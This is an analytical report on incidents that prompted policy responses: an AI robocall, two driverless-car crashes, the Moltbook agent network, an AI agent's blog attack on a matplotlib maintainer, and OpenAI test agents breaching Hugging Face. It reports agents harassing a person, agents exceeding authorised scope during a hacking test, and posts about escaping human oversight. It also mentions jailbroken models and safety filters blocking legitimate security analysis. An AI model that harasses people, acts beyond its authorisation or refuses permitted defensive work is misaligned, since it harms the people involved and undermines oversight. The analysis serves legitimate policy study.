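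The commissioners had to decide whether a cloned voice is "artificial", and the answer does not depend on who ordered the clone or why. It would have been the same if they had known on 2 February that a consultant had staged the calls to provoke them, or if Phillips's campaign had paid for the clone. The ruling was therefore not a case of capture, even if Kramer lied about his motive. After the Flight 800 crash, by contrast, the government would have focused on fuel tanks instead of terrorists if it had known the true cause.

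The ruling also fit the incident poorly. Kramer's message was a recording, and the law already covered prerecorded voices. A consent requirement mainly restrains callers who intend to obey it, and Kramer used someone else's number because he did not expect anyone to find him. Lingo's promise to check its customers and authenticate their numbers came closer to addressing the weakness he had exploited.

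Kramer claims a much larger effect. He said in a radio interview that without him the regulations "would have never changed", and he told the jury that he had probably spurred AI rules in several states. The federal part of his claim is doubtful. The ruling applied a 1991 law without changing its wording. In August 2024 the FCC (2024) did propose further rules in the same proceeding, and Rosenworcel wanted callers to disclose an AI voice at the start of a call. Since Donald Trump won the presidency, the agency has shown signs of loosening regulation instead, Insurance Journal reports. There were still no federal rules on AI in elections when Shapanka advised campaigns on the subject in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

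Many states have passed laws on election deepfakes since the call, but the timing is weak evidence that the call caused them. Newsday's report of Kramer's testimony names no state or statute. Stronger evidence would be a law that cited the call in its findings, or a sponsor who cited it in debate. Even then, legislators had other examples, since several campaign advertisements had used AI-generated images or audio in 2023. Some of these laws may not survive. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new one, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

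### Can a staged incident justify a good rule?

Kramer has compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to show its flaws. This is a serious argument, because a successful test reveals a weakness whatever the tester's motives. A magician spent one morning and was paid $150 to make a recording that at least one voter mistook for the president, and that would be just as true if Kramer had been working for Phillips or a foreign government. A rule that addresses a real weakness is no worse for having a dishonest origin, and refusing to adopt it would leave people unprotected until someone carried out a real attack.

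A staged incident can show what is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often something happens. Starks listed the New Hampshire call among the ways in which "bad actors" were already using cloned voices. If Kramer was telling the truth, the call happened only because he wanted regulation, and it showed nothing about how many people would do the same for ordinary political advantage. That hardly matters for a rule like the FCC's, which imposed little burden, clarified an existing law and met no opposition. It would matter a great deal for a burdensome rule, such as a requirement that officials approve every political recording before release, because legislators who counted a staged case as a natural one would overestimate the rule's benefit.

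Another difference from airport testing is that a security agency authorises its testers, whereas Kramer told Ramer, "I don't ask permission." Nearly 10,000 calls went out with misleading information about voting, and Sullivan spent two days trying to correct it. The FCC learned little from the calls, as it had asked about this danger two months before. Kramer could have proved the same technical point by playing the recording to volunteers and journalists, but he would have received far less coverage, because the deception made the story newsworthy.

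Critics can also reply that rewarding one such stunt invites more. Kramer estimated that his $500 bought $5 million worth of media coverage. A federal ruling followed the robocall in less than three weeks, a jury acquitted him, and he has refused to pay his fines, all of which could encourage imitators. He also risked decades in prison and still owes millions of dollars, which would deter most consultants but would do much less to deter someone abroad or anyone confident of staying anonymous.

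Regulators can adopt a rule after a staged incident and still reduce the reward for staging it. They can adopt only what they could defend if the incident had never happened, explain the decision on those grounds, and penalise the person who staged it regardless of motive. The FCC did most of this by basing the ruling on its earlier inquiry and punishing Kramer under a different law. But Rosenworcel presented the ruling as a quick response to his calls, which gave him the credit he had been claiming.

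## Two car crashes: a driverless claim in Texas and an incomplete report in San Francisco

Two car crashes, neither of them staged, were followed by false or incomplete accounts. In April 2021, a Tesla crashed in Spring, Texas, killing two men. A Texas constable said nobody had been driving, but the owner had been at the wheel, drunk and speeding. In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Its operator, a General Motors subsidiary called Cruise, left the dragging out of its first reports. Cars carry recorders, and the United States has a specialist agency for investigating transport accidents, so a false account was more likely to be exposed in these cases than in most AI incidents.

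### The driverless claim

Shortly after 9 p.m. on Saturday 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in the Houston suburb of Spring, hit a tree and caught fire. Officers found one man in the front passenger seat and the car's 59-year-old owner in the back. Constable Mark Herman, whose precinct responded, told CNN two days later that his investigators were "certain no one was in the driver's seat", according to WISH-TV's *Police say no one was in driver’s seat in fatal Tesla crash*. Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported that the investigators based this on the position of the bodies, and that nobody yet knew whether the car's driver-assistance system had been on.

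That caution soon disappeared. In *Scrutiny of fiery Tesla crash that killed 2 in The Woodlands*, Krisher (2021) reported the empty driver's seat as fact and said that two federal investigations could bring new regulation. The Houston television station that carried his article captioned its video "self-driving Tesla". Tesla's Autopilot system can steer and keep a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to stay ready to take over. It had already played a part in several fatal crashes. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University, called the crash in The Woodlands a watershed moment for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety.

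Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that the data logs "recovered so far" showed Autopilot had been off. He was right, but Tesla was under suspicion and outsiders could not inspect the logs. Tesla's shares fell 3.4% that Monday.

Within five days, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey wrote to NHTSA that safety concerns about such vehicles were becoming a pattern. But in the letter, published by Blumenthal's office (2021), they also noted that the police and Musk disagreed, and they asked investigators to determine the exact cause before recommending changes, which was a better response than Flight 800 received in 1996.

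### How investigators put the driver back in his seat

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, as it had Flight 800. This federal agency determines the causes of transport accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, so it has no rules of its own to defend when it looks for a cause. It publishes facts as it confirms them, labelled as provisional, and gives its judgement on the cause only at the end of the investigation.

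The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gave the first facts in May 2021. The owner's home security camera had filmed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him. The car left the road after only about 550 feet, so they had little opportunity to change places. Investigators also drove a matching Tesla to the scene. Autopilot needs its speed control and steering to run together, but the steering would not engage on that stretch of road because there were no painted lane lines to follow. The speed control would.

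The fire had destroyed one of the car's storage devices, but investigators recovered the restraint control module, which records data about the car's motion, seat belts and air bags. It contained the event data recorder, which stores speed, pedal and similar data for a few seconds around a crash. The NTSB took the damaged module to its own laboratory instead of relying on Tesla's account of the logs. In October, NTSB (2021) reported that both front seats had been occupied at the time of the crash and that an impact had bent the steering wheel.

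The final report came out in February 2023, almost twenty-two months after the crash. According to Krisher (2023), *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, the recorder showed the driver's seat belt fastened and the accelerator moving in a way "consistent with driver activity" during the last five seconds. The car had reached 67 mph, but its speed control would not have exceeded 30 mph on that road. The driver had apparently hit the air bag hard enough to deform the steering wheel, then moved into the back. His blood alcohol was almost twice the legal limit, and he had taken two sedating antihistamines.

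The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control due to alcohol, combined with the effects of the antihistamines. Shepardson and Jin reported that investigators also found no sign that the owner had ever used Autopilot in the car.

Herman's officers read too much into the body in the back seat. One would expect to find a body there if nobody was driving, but it is also quite likely if a driver survived the impact and tried to get away from a fire at the front of the car. By Bayes' rule, the body's position therefore did little to separate the two explanations. The autopsy listed smoke inhalation among the causes of the driver's death, which suggests he was still breathing after the fire started.

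Each of the NTSB's clues was open to objection too. A fastened belt does not prove that anyone was wearing it, and a recorder shows that a pedal moved, but not who pressed it. But the evidence came from a home camera, a damaged module, a bent wheel and a road test, and no single error or forgery could have produced all of it. The clues in Olympic Destroyer lacked this independence.

Event data recorders do not always store this much. NHTSA studied recorders from different carmakers and found that they stored between 9 and 405 data items beyond those listed in the federal recorder standard. The more driving a car does itself, the more investigators need to know which system was active, whether it issued a warning and whether the driver overrode it.

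A later crash in the same county shows how quickly good data can correct a first account. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla ran off a road in Katy at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. *Video appears to show Tesla speeding, jumping curb* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the driver told deputies the car had been on Autopilot. Twenty-six days after the crash, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reported that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced assistance system, but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. His statement was true but incomplete. The NTSB left the probable cause open because it still had to work out why he pressed the pedal.

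### Did the Texas crash lead to the federal reporting order?

On 29 June 2021, seventy-three days after the crash in Spring, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency had never collected this information systematically. The NTSB had described the home camera footage in its May report, but the final account of the Spring crash did not come for another nineteen months.

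The link between the crash and the order is weak. The best evidence is the timing and a statement in IndustryWeek's *US to Require Crash Reports for Driver-Assistance Autos* (2021) that demands for oversight grew after the crash. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) cites no particular crash in its reasons. It relies on the novelty of the technology and on a vehicle safety law meant to prevent injuries before they happen. *Autonomous car makers must report crashes to federal government* (Krisher, 2021), published the day NHTSA issued the order, does not mention the Spring crash either. It presents the order as following 31 federal investigations since 2015 of crashes involving driver assistance. Autopilot was involved in 25 of them, which included ten deaths.

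Tighter oversight was also coming before the crash in Spring, Texas. According to WardsAuto, Markey and Blumenthal introduced a bill on monitoring drivers' attention in July 2020. In December 2020, NHTSA asked for public comment on possible regulations. In March 2021, under a new administration, it said it was reviewing its rules for autonomous vehicles, and the new transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, told Congress that policy had not caught up with the technology. The crash probably added to the pressure on NHTSA and may have brought the order forward a little, but the evidence for its influence is weaker than in the robocall case, where a commissioner cited the incident when he voted.

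Knowing the truth would not have changed the order either. The order applies only when an automated or assistance system was in use at or just before the crash, so the Spring crash would not have qualified, based on the NTSB's findings. The wider worry about Autopilot was also justified, as a later NHTSA investigation concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The false claim therefore does not meet the test for capture.

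NHTSA's choice of response also helped. An order to report crashes doesn't commit the government to a theory of what caused them, and the government can use the reports to correct a mistaken theory later. If NHTSA had instead cited the driverless claim from Spring to require Tesla to install a device that detects an empty driver's seat, it would have been acting on something that never happened.

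### What Cruise told regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise later explained that the taxi's software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car, with the woman underneath it, pulled forward to get out of traffic.

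Early news reports wrongly said the taxi had caused the initial collision, and Cruise's leaders became preoccupied with correcting the error. They gave journalists a video that stopped just before the taxi hit her, and they never told the press about the dragging.

By the next morning, Cruise's leadership and more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging. That day the company briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other agencies. It planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. But the internet connection probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Some of the presenters hadn't known about it and found out "on the fly" as the video played, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on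 robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Other officials got a fuller account. Cruise employees said they showed the complete video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments on the same day and discussed the dragging with them. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours of its meeting.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports. The federal order then required a report within one day of such a crash and an update within ten, and neither mentioned it. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, pointed out that the dragging appeared in the thirty-day report. In the meantime, Cruise's managers had realised that some regulators had not seen the whole video, but they did not correct the record. Fortune (2024) reported that the outside lawyers concluded the company had a "myopic focus" on its reputation.

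The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, twenty-two days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California and accused the company of showing it only part of the video. NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October, and a recall followed. Cruise then replaced its senior managers and dismissed many of its staff.

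### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

The day after the suspension, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. The following January, Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis.

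ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's finding that the evidence reviewed so far "does not establish" that leaders or employees sought to mislead regulators. Axios reported this as a finding of no intentional deception, but an absence of proof is weaker than a finding of innocence, particularly when the accused company is paying for the inquiry. The firm interviewed none of the regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith noted that the report also has almost nothing on Cruise's dealings with General Motors, although both companies were the firm's clients.

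There is evidence of good faith. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video and discussed the dragging with the police, which a company determined to hide it would be unlikely to do. The report blames poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. But bad coordination cannot explain why Cruise stayed silent after it knew that regulators had missed part of the video, and internet problems cannot explain why its written report was incomplete.

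Smart Cities Dive reported that by January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating too. The Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 that June. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November federal prosecutors in San Francisco criminally charged the company with filing a false report. Cruise admitted filing the report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the case on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

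This admission goes well beyond what the law firm was willing to say ten months earlier, which is why an inquiry that a company commissions into itself should not be treated as conclusive about intent. The admission concerns the company as a whole and does not show that every employee in those meetings meant to deceive. The fines came to about $2.1 million, and losing the permit almost certainly cost Cruise far more.

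Cruise's silence also affected policy for a short time. The DMV complained that the silence had impeded its oversight. Cruise kept its permit for three weeks after the crash, then lost it partly because of the crash, once the full facts were known. Inaction obtained by hiding the facts counts as capture, so this was probably a brief case of it. Its length depends on when the DMV would have acted if it had seen the whole video on the first day.

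### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

The people who first described the two crashes had different information and different motives. In Spring, Texas, both occupants were dead, so the police spoke first. They had seen where the bodies lay but had not read the car's data. Herman had nothing obvious to gain, and he did not say that Autopilot was driving. Other people inferred that from the claim that the Tesla's driver's seat was empty. This gave Tesla's critics an example that appeared to prove their case, at least for a while.

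In San Francisco, Cruise spoke first, held the video and had a real error to correct. Everything it told reporters about the Nissan was true, which made its incomplete account persuasive and perhaps helped its staff feel they were being honest. Cruise stood to gain public trust and keep its permit. Its omission hid the part of the crash for which its software was responsible, whereas the police in Texas had mistakenly overstated the machine's role.

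Both errors came to light because whoever first described the crash did not control all the evidence. The Texas police could not prevent the NTSB from reading the module, and nobody had to take Musk's word, because a federal laboratory could check the part of his claim that mattered. In San Francisco, several agencies had dealt with Cruise about the crash, and at least two of them compared what they knew. This second safeguard depended more on luck, because if Cruise had given every agency the shortened video it gave the press, the dragging might have stayed hidden for longer, though the woman's injuries and the position of the car would still have raised questions.

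Speed also mattered. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit about three weeks after the crash, whereas the NTSB took almost two years to fully explain a single-car crash. The NTSB partly made up for this by reporting early on what the home camera had filmed. Some people have proposed an equivalent board for AI, and its designers should consider publishing confirmed facts early in the same way. A board's influence is limited, however. Before the Spring crash, the NTSB had asked NHTSA and Tesla to restrict Autopilot to roads where it could operate safely, and neither did.

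### What the federal order requires now

NHTSA penalised the omission in San Francisco under an order it issued after the false story in Texas. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It distinguishes Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, which steer and control speed under a driver's constant supervision, from automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which can do all the driving in at least some conditions. The order covers a crash if the system was engaged, or if someone tried to engage it, at any time from thirty seconds before the crash until its end.

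| What the crash involved | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, transport to hospital, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or an inflated air bag | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A towed vehicle and none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the car struck something |

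A company must report a crash even if it knows of it only from a news story or a lawsuit and has not verified the facts. This prevents companies from delaying by claiming to be unsure, but NHTSA's database therefore contains allegations as well as established events. A company that discovers an error in a report should tell NHTSA as soon as possible. Failing to report fully and truthfully can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

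Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contact NHTSA directly after a notable crash. The longer deadline is reasonable, since a rushed report is more likely to be wrong, but Cruise contacted NHTSA promptly and still didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

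NHTSA has dropped the separate ten-day update. A company must now send an update within a month if it learns something materially new about certain items, including the crash narrative. When several companies are responsible for one vehicle, only one has to report, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. But the duplicate reports also gave the agency a second account to compare with the first.

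Consumer Reports criticised NHTSA for no longer requiring reports when a car using driver assistance needs towing but nobody goes to hospital, and for doing nothing about underreporting. Companies have also sometimes recorded driver assistance as automated driving in their reports, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the entries. Such a mistake can shift the apparent responsibility from a driver to a machine even when the report describes the crash itself correctly.

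Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, although an outsider would most easily notice an omission like Cruise's there. The quality of these reports could soon matter more, because in July 2026 the Trump administration was responding to a series of mishaps by developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

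## Supposed AI agents with people behind them: Moltbook and the matplotlib dispute

Investigators of the two car crashes could read data from the vehicles, but the public had no comparable data in two disputes of early 2026 over AI agents. Such agents are programs built on language models that can post online, write code and do other tasks with little supervision. One dispute concerned Moltbook, a social network advertised as only for AI agents, where posts about escaping human control alarmed readers. The other began when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, rejected an agent's code and an attack on him appeared on the agent's blog. In both, the doubt was whether people had passed for AI models, the reverse of the more familiar worry that an AI model will pass for a person.

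### Who could post on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It looked like the discussion site Reddit, but humans were supposed to read, not post. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within seventy-two hours. Accounts debated their own consciousness, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning a point after which AI progress escapes human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described it as "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

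The security company Wiz examined Moltbook and within minutes found a key in its public code that let anyone read and change the whole database. Wiz confirmed that outsiders could change posts by editing a live one. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. One person could have registered millions more with a simple program. People could also post as "agents" by sending an ordinary web request, because the site could not check whether an AI model had written the text. Moltbook's team closed the security holes about three hours after Wiz first contacted them on 31 January, and Wiz published its findings on 2 February, less than a week after the site's launch.

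Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". This is right about who owned the bots but doesn't establish who chose the words. Someone with 88 busy agents probably typed very little of what the agents posted, but could have told all of them to write about overthrowing humanity. Because any visitor could alter the open database, its records are poor evidence of who wrote what. The Network Contagion Research Institute analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called their authorship "fundamentally ambiguous".

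Several people had reasons to make the agents look more remarkable than they were. The excitement drove a joke cryptocurrency up 1,800%, and Moltbook was collecting sign-ups for another product. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. His finding is more credible because his employer, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, campaigns on the dangers of AI and might have been expected to welcome the alarm.

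### Telling agents from people by posting rhythm

Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to settle the question with timing. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent on a schedule called a heartbeat. For Moltbook the schedule was every four hours or longer. At each heartbeat the agent reads the site, may post something, and goes dormant again. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner who tells it to post right now breaks the pattern. Li measured this with a standard statistic:

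coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose one account posts after gaps of 4, 5, 5 and 6 hours, and another after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours. Both average five hours between posts, but the first scores about 0.16 and the second 1.6. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as showing human influence. Li excluded comments from the score because an agent can reply at once when another account mentions it.

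The data covered fourteen days and included 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts. Only 9,838 of those accounts had posted at least five times, the minimum for the method.

| Score | Li's reading | Accounts | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The 54.8% is a share of the accounts that posted often enough to classify, and amounts to about a tenth of all accounts in the data. It does not measure how much of the site's text people wrote.

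Li then looked for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The accounts that first discussed consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all posted irregularly. Li traced the phrase "my human" to a list of topics that Moltbook suggested to agents, and reached no conclusion about the claims of a secret language.

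The anti-human manifestos matter most for AI policy, but the timing evidence on them was weak. The first account to post one scored 0.88, in the unclear range. Li still judged the theme to be human-made because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after Moltbook shut down for about two days and made owners reconnect their agents. But the share for "my human" also fell almost fourfold, more than for three of the themes that Li attributed to people, so a steep fall is not enough to show that a person wrote the posts. The search also picked out the first post containing certain keywords, which may not be the post that people shared. The earliest "consciousness" post, for example, was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

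The shutdown was also Li's main check on the method, but Li describes the result in two incompatible ways. In one passage, human-run accounts came back first, and 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours were irregular. In another, agents on a heartbeat resumed before their owners returned. Li had no sample of accounts whose owners had confirmed how they ran them, so the classification's error rate is unknown. Promotional wording and owners' profiles showed no relationship to the timing classes. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

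Later studies weaken the case that irregular timing indicates human control. In *Form Without Function* (2026), 99 of the 100 most active accounts counted as irregular, yet most acted too fast to be human. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. That study combined posts with comments, so it does not directly refute Li's percentages. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary reasons an agent might drift off schedule: the owner's laptop shuts down, the owner runs out of paid usage, or the agent wakes to answer a mention. Regular timing is better evidence of automation, because nobody posts exactly on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. But it shows when a program ran, not who picked the subject. An agent told to publish a manifesto every four hours would look autonomous. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which uses Li's method to study online markets, claims only to detect "automation-consistent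 behavior".

Li's results, especially alongside Stewart's work on the screenshots, are still a good reason to doubt that agents came up with the alarming posts unaided. They do not justify dismissing the whole site as a hoax, because many thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another, though mostly in shallow exchanges. In the early data, however, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. They posted nearly all of these on 5 February, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributed the comments to one operator, although their wording varied more than one would expect from a single operator.

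### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Willison (2026) described the code as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set that task aside for beginners. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on Rathbun's blog, attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of "gatekeeping". An apology followed, but the post attacking him stayed online.

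In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had gone straight to its blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article.

Records from GitHub, the site where the exchange took place, show that Rathbun was active at regular intervals for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person working by hand would have had to stay awake for more than two days, so a program was almost certainly running. But its operator could have prompted the attack with a single line, and the public record would look the same.

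The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw and switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator claimed to have supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", but whether they had told the agent what to say was the point in dispute.

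The operator also released SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file of instructions that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, refuse to "stand down" when it was right and champion free speech. The agent was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". The file contained no order to retaliate and none of the elaborate tricks used to get round a model's safety training, but it did invite the agent to rewrite the file. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, and that the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. Those lines could therefore have come from the operator, the agent itself or other accounts it encountered there.

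Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. The long posts came too quickly for a human author and contained obvious invented facts, while the operator's own writing had spelling mistakes and a different style. Hardly anyone would have expected a dispute over a minor code change to become famous. But the denial and the instruction file both come from an anonymous person who had good reason to play down their role and who left the agent running for six days after the attack. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists.

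His estimate is reasonable, but one piece of evidence for it is weak. To support the possibility of a human impostor, he cited Li's study as finding that people masquerading as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, which is the misreading described above. Within weeks, a doubtful classification from the Moltbook dispute had become evidence in the matplotlib dispute.

### Degrees of autonomy

Asking whether "a human or an AI" was responsible leaves out most of the possibilities, which range from a person having typed the words to no person having intended them.

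| Degree | What the person did | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | Wrote the text and posted it under an agent's name | The site's login and request records |
| Ordered | Told the agent to write this particular post | The operator's messages to the agent |
| Approved | Saw the agent's plan or draft and let it go ahead | The messages, with times, and a record of what the operator had opened |
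| Primed | Gave the agent a character or standing instructions that made such a post likely | Dated versions of the instructions |
| Unintended | Set a harmless task and neither wanted nor expected the post | A complete transcript with no such order, and repeat runs in which the agent does something similar |

Shambaugh's 75% figure covers both "primed" and "unintended" behavior, and he thinks the truth lies between the two. Li's method cannot distinguish them either. It would classify an agent primed to write manifestos and then left to run on its heartbeat as autonomous, and a harmless agent on an unreliable laptop as human-influenced.

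The cases in the lower rows are harder to prove. One message can show that an operator ordered a post, but showing that nobody did requires the complete record, which the person under suspicion usually holds. Shambaugh asked to see the history of Rathbun's instruction file, and the operator supplied only a version of it. This difficulty makes "the AI did it by itself" a convenient claim for an operator who wants to avoid blame, and for anyone staging an incident to frighten people about AI. An AI company may prefer to blame a careless or malicious user. Lack of intent also doesn't excuse the operator, who could have stopped the agent as soon as the attack appeared.

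Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of human involvement makes little difference, because either way someone can now harass a stranger easily and without being traced. He is right as far as the victims are concerned, and the remedies he proposes, such as identifying agents and making their operators liable, would help at every level of the table. The degree matters much more for rules about the models themselves. If the operator ordered the attack, it was misuse, and the obvious response is to punish the operator. If nobody intended it, then fairly ordinary instructions were enough to produce harmful conduct, which is an argument for testing models more strictly before release. A legislator who used the case to justify such testing would be assuming that the attack was unintended, which nobody has established.

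### What governments did

No official or legislator appears to have cited either episode as a reason for a rule. On 5 February China's information technology regulator warned of security risks in OpenClaw, and CGTN (2026) mentioned Moltbook in its report only as background. The Dutch data protection authority issued a similar warning a week later, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Both warnings concerned real weaknesses in the software, which were equally serious whether people or agents wrote the posts. A member of the House of Lords asked the British government on 9 February about the risks of autonomous agents, but the question, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not name Moltbook. The closest link to a legislature is a newsletter, AZ AI Agenda, which suggested the agents' talk of "escaping human oversight" as a subject for the Arizona Legislature's new AI committee.

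Policy researchers mostly drew the sounder lesson from Moltbook. Carnegie Endowment (2026) stressed how hard it becomes to trace authorship when a few people run very many agents, and Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* blamed weak identity checks. Researchers calling for changes to the European Union's AI Act were less careful about the matplotlib case. In May, they wrote in Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) that an autonomous agent "went rogue" and acted "independently", leaving out the doubt about the operator. By contrast, the title of the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, says the agent "Allegedly" published the post.

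In September two members of the US House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) connects the bill to the attack on Hugging Face and to other incidents that summer in which agents took unauthorised actions during testing.

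## The OpenAI and Hugging Face attack: who did it and what the records could prove

In the matplotlib dispute, the operator never released the agent's complete transcript. In a much larger incident in July 2026, complete or nearly complete transcripts existed, but they belonged to the company whose models carried out the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking ability. It took another five weeks to learn how many agents had taken part and what they were trying to do, and parts of the answer still depend on OpenAI's own account.

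### What the victim could tell

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions over a weekend from many short-lived computing environments. The company concluded that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", apparently built on software meant for security research.

The conclusion was right, but the log could not fully support it. As with the agent MJ Rathbun, the log showed that a program was running but not whether a person had picked the target.

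Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a "jailbroken hosted model", a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safety training, or an "unrestricted open-weight one", which anyone can download and run. Both guesses assumed that an outsider was deliberately misusing AI, and both were wrong. On 20 July, when the culprit was still unnamed, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the attack a shift "from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations".

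If nothing more had come out, a legislator might reasonably have proposed tighter limits on downloadable models. Such a rule would not have addressed the actual source of the danger, a developer's internal testing. It could also have hurt the victim, Hugging Face, which relied on a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse its log. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands.

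### How two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour in its own network. Staff linked the behaviour to a hacking test called ExploitGym, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

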